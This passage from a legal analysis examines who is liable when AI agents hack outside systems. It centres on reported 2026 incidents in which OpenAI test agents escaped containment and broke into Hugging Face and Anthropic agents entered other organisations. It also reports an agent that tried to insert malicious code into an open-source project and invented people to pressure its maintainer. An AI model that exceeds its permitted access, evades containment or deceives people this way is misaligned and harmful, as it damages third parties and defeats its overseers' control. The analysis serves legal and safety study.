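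Britain has a similar problem. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that the country's hacking statute dates from 1990 and that the law may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do serious harm online.

### Negligence by the developer

Negligence doesn't require intent, so Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests it may fit better than the CFAA. The victim has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

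A company that starts a dangerous activity normally has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure outsiders. OpenAI ran a hacking test, so a court would probably find that it owed some duty of care to people whose systems the agents might reach. The duty is less certain when a criminal misuses a released model, because people generally don't have to prevent strangers from committing crimes. A victim could respond that the developer increased the danger by giving criminals a new tool.

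**Breach.** A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. American judges sometimes express this as a comparison, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose stopping a test after a suspicious alert would cost $50,000, and continuing carries a 2% chance of a break-in that costs outsiders $10 million. The expected harm is $200,000, so a careful company would stop. If the chance were only 0.1%, the expected harm would be $10,000, and continuing might be reasonable. Nobody can calculate such probabilities precisely for AI agents, but a jury can estimate them roughly from a developer's own test results and past incidents.

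There is good evidence of a breach of duty in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters and let the tests resume after agents had taken over a shared service. The company later admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The research paper behind the test had also described agents exploiting vulnerabilities other than those assigned. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 didn't count because the model had used a different flaw, according to Seldo's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they*. That was a warning that agents ignore the intended route, though finding another flaw in a practice target is very different from attacking a real company.

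OpenAI could reply that isolating the agents was the reasonable precaution and that they got around it in a way nobody had anticipated. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each decision to reduce safeguards, which risks they considered and how they meant to contain them. Such a record could support OpenAI's defence, but could also defeat it if it includes an engineer's warning.

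**Causation.** The victim must show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness. This is fairly easy to show if the developer's own agent broke in. If a criminal used a chatbot, the developer can argue that the criminal would have got the same exploit from an open-weight model or a security forum. Evidence on uplift therefore matters in court, even though the state definition doesn't require it.

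The developer can also argue that the criminal's decision to attack broke the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. This argument fails if the danger of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves guests' room keys on an unattended counter can't avoid liability for a theft by blaming the thief. Similarly, a developer that removes a filter designed to stop ransomware gangs would struggle to argue that a gang's use of the model was unforeseeable. A state spy service that finds an ingenious way around a strong filter is more likely to bear the legal responsibility alone.

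Negligence law compensates injury and property damage much more readily than purely economic loss, which is a serious obstacle for victims of hacking. If a hack closes a hospital, a patient injured because the laboratory was offline has a conventional claim, and the hospital can argue that its encrypted records are damaged property. But a supplier that loses sales during the closure probably can't recover anything. If an AI agent only copies files, the victim may have large investigation costs but no property damage. Section 1030(g) would cover those costs, but negligence law might not.

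### Product liability

In much of the United States, a company that sells a defective product is liable for injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful. California's courts have let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since 1969. If a car's steering fails, both the driver and any pedestrian the car hits can sue the manufacturer. A commentary published by Mondaq therefore overstates its case when it argues that this law doesn't suit the July incidents because the victims hadn't bought or used a product.

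Product liability is hard to apply to AI-enabled attacks. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a prototype that OpenAI had never sold. Product liability also rarely covers purely economic loss. Even if the model was on the market, the victim must identify a defect. An agent that attacks a hospital during an office task has plainly malfunctioned, but a model that writes an exploit for a user who claims to be a security tester may be working as designed.

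The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult.

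Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. A patient in Lyon whose treatment failed because an agent shut down a laboratory could claim, but the hospital couldn't claim for its repairs and lost income. Data theft that leaves the original files intact probably wouldn't be covered either.

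Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product owes the same compensation even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. This helps injured individuals when a criminal exploits a weakness in a product. If a model helped the criminal, however, they would still have to persuade a court that this made the model defective. A developer has a defence if it never put the product on the market, so the directive would do little for the victims of an escaped prototype. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

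### Is running an AI agent like using explosives?

American courts impose strict liability, or liability without fault, on a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. The commentary published by Mondaq argues that courts should extend this rule to escaped AI agents. It relies on six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A court weighs the factors together and doesn't need to find all of them.

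| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Agents from two leading developers broke into real companies | Anthropic found only three incidents in 141,006 test runs |
| Harm likely to be great | The same skills could disable hospitals | Reported damage in 2026 was modest |
| Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk | Well-funded developers failed to control their agents | Better isolation or an earlier shutdown might have prevented the attacks |
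| Not a common activity | Few companies run hacking agents with filters switched off | Ordinary use of AI agents is widespread |
| Unsuitable place | The test environments had a route to the internet | An isolated data centre is a suitable place for such a test |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Outsiders bear a risk they never accepted | Tests reveal dangerous abilities before a model's release |

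Whether strict liability applies depends heavily on how the activity is defined. Using AI agents is too common and too useful to compare with blasting, but testing a model's hacking ability with its filters off and a path to the internet is a much better candidate.

The factor about reasonable care is a problem for victims who seek strict liability. If OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the test in June, ordinary negligence law already covers the case and a court has less reason to add strict liability. In response, the commentary cites the British AI Security Institute's tests, in which agents had internet access by design and went beyond their instructions without any barrier failing. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. But the institute could have used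 a copy of the internet instead of the real one, so the tests don't prove that care was useless.

Strict liability would give developers a strong incentive to keep agents contained, because they would pay for every escape. It could also discourage the tests that reveal what a model can do. A court would be more willing to impose strict liability if the tests mainly benefited the developer, or if evidence accumulated that no containment works. On the facts known so far, a victim has a better chance of winning a negligence claim.

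### The business that deployed the agent

Companies will run many agents that they had no part in training, as did the software company whose agent broke into a hospital's computers during a weekend test. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the software company would be the user, so it would be more likely than the model's developer to have "accessed" those computers. But it would have the same defense to a CFAA claim as the developer, because it never intended the agent to enter them.

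Negligence is again the more realistic claim. The hospital would ask whether the company restricted the agent to its own network addresses, gave it only the passwords it needed and assigned someone to watch it. A company that did none of these things would have little excuse. A company whose engineer approved 200 commands without reading them would be in almost as weak a position, because an employer is liable for its staff's careless work.

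A company can't easily shift the blame to its AI agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website gave the passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's new rule against blaming autonomous AI also applies to businesses that only use the AI.

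The deploying company can try to recover the damages it pays from the model's developer, although their contract may limit the amount. The hospital isn't a party to that contract, so it can sue both. If a California jury finds the developer 60% responsible and the deploying company 40% responsible for a $10 million economic loss, and the deploying company is bankrupt, the hospital can collect the full $10 million from the developer. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to sue a wealthy developer even if someone else made the more obvious mistake.

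### The victim with poor security

A criminal can't use the hospital's failure to update its server as a defense, but poor security can reduce what the hospital recovers from a negligent company. If a jury attributes 30% of a $10 million loss to the hospital, the hospital would receive $7 million. In California and New York, it could recover something even if it was 80% at fault, but in Illinois it would get nothing if its share exceeded 50%.

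The hospital may also owe money to other people. Federal health privacy rules require it to assess the risks to patients' electronic records and protect the records with reasonable safeguards. It must notify affected patients of a breach without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also tell the government by the same deadline. State laws add shorter deadlines for many organisations, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose poor security is unfair to consumers.

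Patients can also sue. California law allows a patient to claim $1,000 for the negligent release of medical information without proving any financial loss. In 2014 a state appeals court rejected a claim potentially worth about $4 billion over a stolen computer that held about four million patients' records, because the patients hadn't alleged that an unauthorised person had viewed the records. If an AI agent copies such records and no human ever opens them, a hospital would have a similar defence. The patients might answer that the records had ended up in logs that the developer's staff could read.

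Breach notification law relies on the victim noticing the intrusion. Anthropic's models entered three organisations, and two of them did not notice. The notification statutes generally bind the organisation that holds the personal data, not the intruder. Under the state frontier laws, incident reports go to officials, so those laws don't ensure that the victim finds out either.

Poor security can also harm strangers. OpenAI's agents used a Modal customer's program as a base, and the customer had left that program exposed, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. The customer was a victim, but Hugging Face could in theory argue that the customer's carelessness helped the agents reach Hugging Face. American courts have been reluctant to make one hacked company pay for an attack on another with which it had no relationship. If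 they began to do so, small businesses with old servers could face huge claims.

### Lawsuits and investigations after July 2026

State officials were the first to act. In August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General (2026)). On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of an investigation into OpenAI's safeguards (Alabama Attorney General (2026)).

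On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law by accessing Hugging Face's computers, taking data and introducing harmful code. LASST's central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

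LASST doesn't own any of the computers involved, and Hugging Face hasn't joined the case, so LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a private plaintiff sue over an unlawful business practice if it has itself lost money or property. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST says it qualifies because it spent staff time and resources on the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but LASST must still show that OpenAI's conduct caused it a genuine loss. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction under this law, but not damages.

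Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on 1 June, before the attack. The claims include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state later cited the hacks when it asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party (National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*). The case began over harm to ChatGPT's users, so it may not produce a clear ruling on liability for break-ins.

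California's own suit, filed on 16 November, may be the more important test case. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community, such as polluting a river. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to hack anyone, but it must connect the company's tests with a danger to the public. One break-in at a technology company is weak evidence of such a danger, but the state also cites the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks.

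NPR reports that California wants monetary damages, but according to the complaint's title, the state is seeking civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be only $200,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would probably matter more to the company than the penalty in either case.

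In November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a much broader suit, seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). The complaint lists incidents such as an AI agent's access to an Australian government healthcare database, but its main argument is that the companies can't control the systems they are building. A judge may be reluctant to decide the future of a whole industry under a law that normally deals with false advertising and unfair sales methods.

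None of these plaintiffs is an organisation whose systems the agents entered. No prosecutor appears to have announced charges over the July incidents. Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI on the response, has until July 2028 to bring a claim under the CFAA's two-year limit.

### Proposals to change who pays

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic also said in a filing for its planned share sale that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, even a perfect liability rule would leave many victims of a disaster uncompensated, because the company would run out of money before paying them all.

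A House Democrat has published draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress hasn't passed it.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, began as an attempt to protect developers from such suits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early draft that gave civil immunity for harm from an AI model certified by an approved private body. Another version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). If a certified agent had shut down the hospital, the immunity would have ended the hospital's case, while the presumption would only have made the case harder to win.

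Legislators removed both. The enacted law tells a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for organisations that assess AI risks, but it doesn't require developers to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer could show a jury that it had passed an audit, and the hospital could reply that the auditor never tested the agent against an outdated server. The law also creates no liability solely for failing to meet such a standard. The law therefore has only a small effect on civil claims, and hardly any on claims over the 2026 incidents, which happened before the standards existed.

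### Can victims use the frontier laws?

None of the three states' acts gives victims a private right to sue (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). If a developer ignores its published framework and its AI agent then disables a hospital, the state can collect a penalty, but the hospital gets none of it.

In California, private plaintiffs may be able to enforce SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law. Courts have allowed them to use that law to challenge violations of statutes that give them no right to sue, unless the legislature clearly meant to prevent such suits. SB 53 reserves its civil penalties for the attorney general, but a plaintiff who asks only for an injunction isn't seeking a penalty. A developer would answer that the legislature wanted a single expert enforcer rather than hundreds of private ones.

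A victim could also use the violation as evidence of negligence. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of victim. If a large developer violated SB 53 by promising in its framework to stop any test within an hour of an escape and then letting one run for a week, the hospital could ask the court to apply this presumption. The developer would reply that SB 53 is about disasters above the harm threshold, and that a $5 million attack on one hospital isn't the kind of injury the legislature meant to prevent. That argument is strong for ordinary attacks but would be weak if the attack caused a catastrophe.

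Without the presumption, the broken promise could still be useful evidence. California's courts let juries consider a company's internal safety rules when deciding what reasonable care required. New York's courts won't treat a breach as evidence of negligence if the rule demanded more than reasonable care. In Illinois, a company's own rules don't by themselves create a legal duty. A victim would therefore do best with a promise that matches what other careful developers do. A promise to stop a test within an hour looks like a normal precaution if five competitors do the same, but if only one company has ever made it, that company can say it was being unusually cautious.

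A developer can follow its framework perfectly and still be negligent if the framework is weak, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit can be negligent in fog. Because the framework is public, a victim can read it before suing and ask the court for the test results behind it.

The table compares ordinary liability with the three states' frontier laws.

| | Hacking crimes | Civil liability | State frontier laws |
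|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone | Anyone who wrongfully causes harm, including developers, deployers and careless holders of data | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones |
| Trigger | Unauthorised access, damage or extortion, including attempts | Harm, or for an injunction a continuing unlawful practice or nuisance | Developing or releasing a frontier model, and certain incidents |
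| Timing | After the act | Usually after the harm | Mostly before any harm |
| Size of harm | No minimum for basic unauthorised access | Usually any provable loss; $5,000 or another listed harm under the CFAA | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Fault | Intentional access for most offences | Carelessness for negligence; none for defective products or abnormally dangerous activities | Failure to comply, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
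| Enforcer | Prosecutors | Victims, and attorneys general for unfair competition and public nuisance | State attorneys general |
| Remedy | Prison, fines and forfeiture | Compensation, injunctions and, in some state suits, penalties | Civil penalties, with no compensation for victims |
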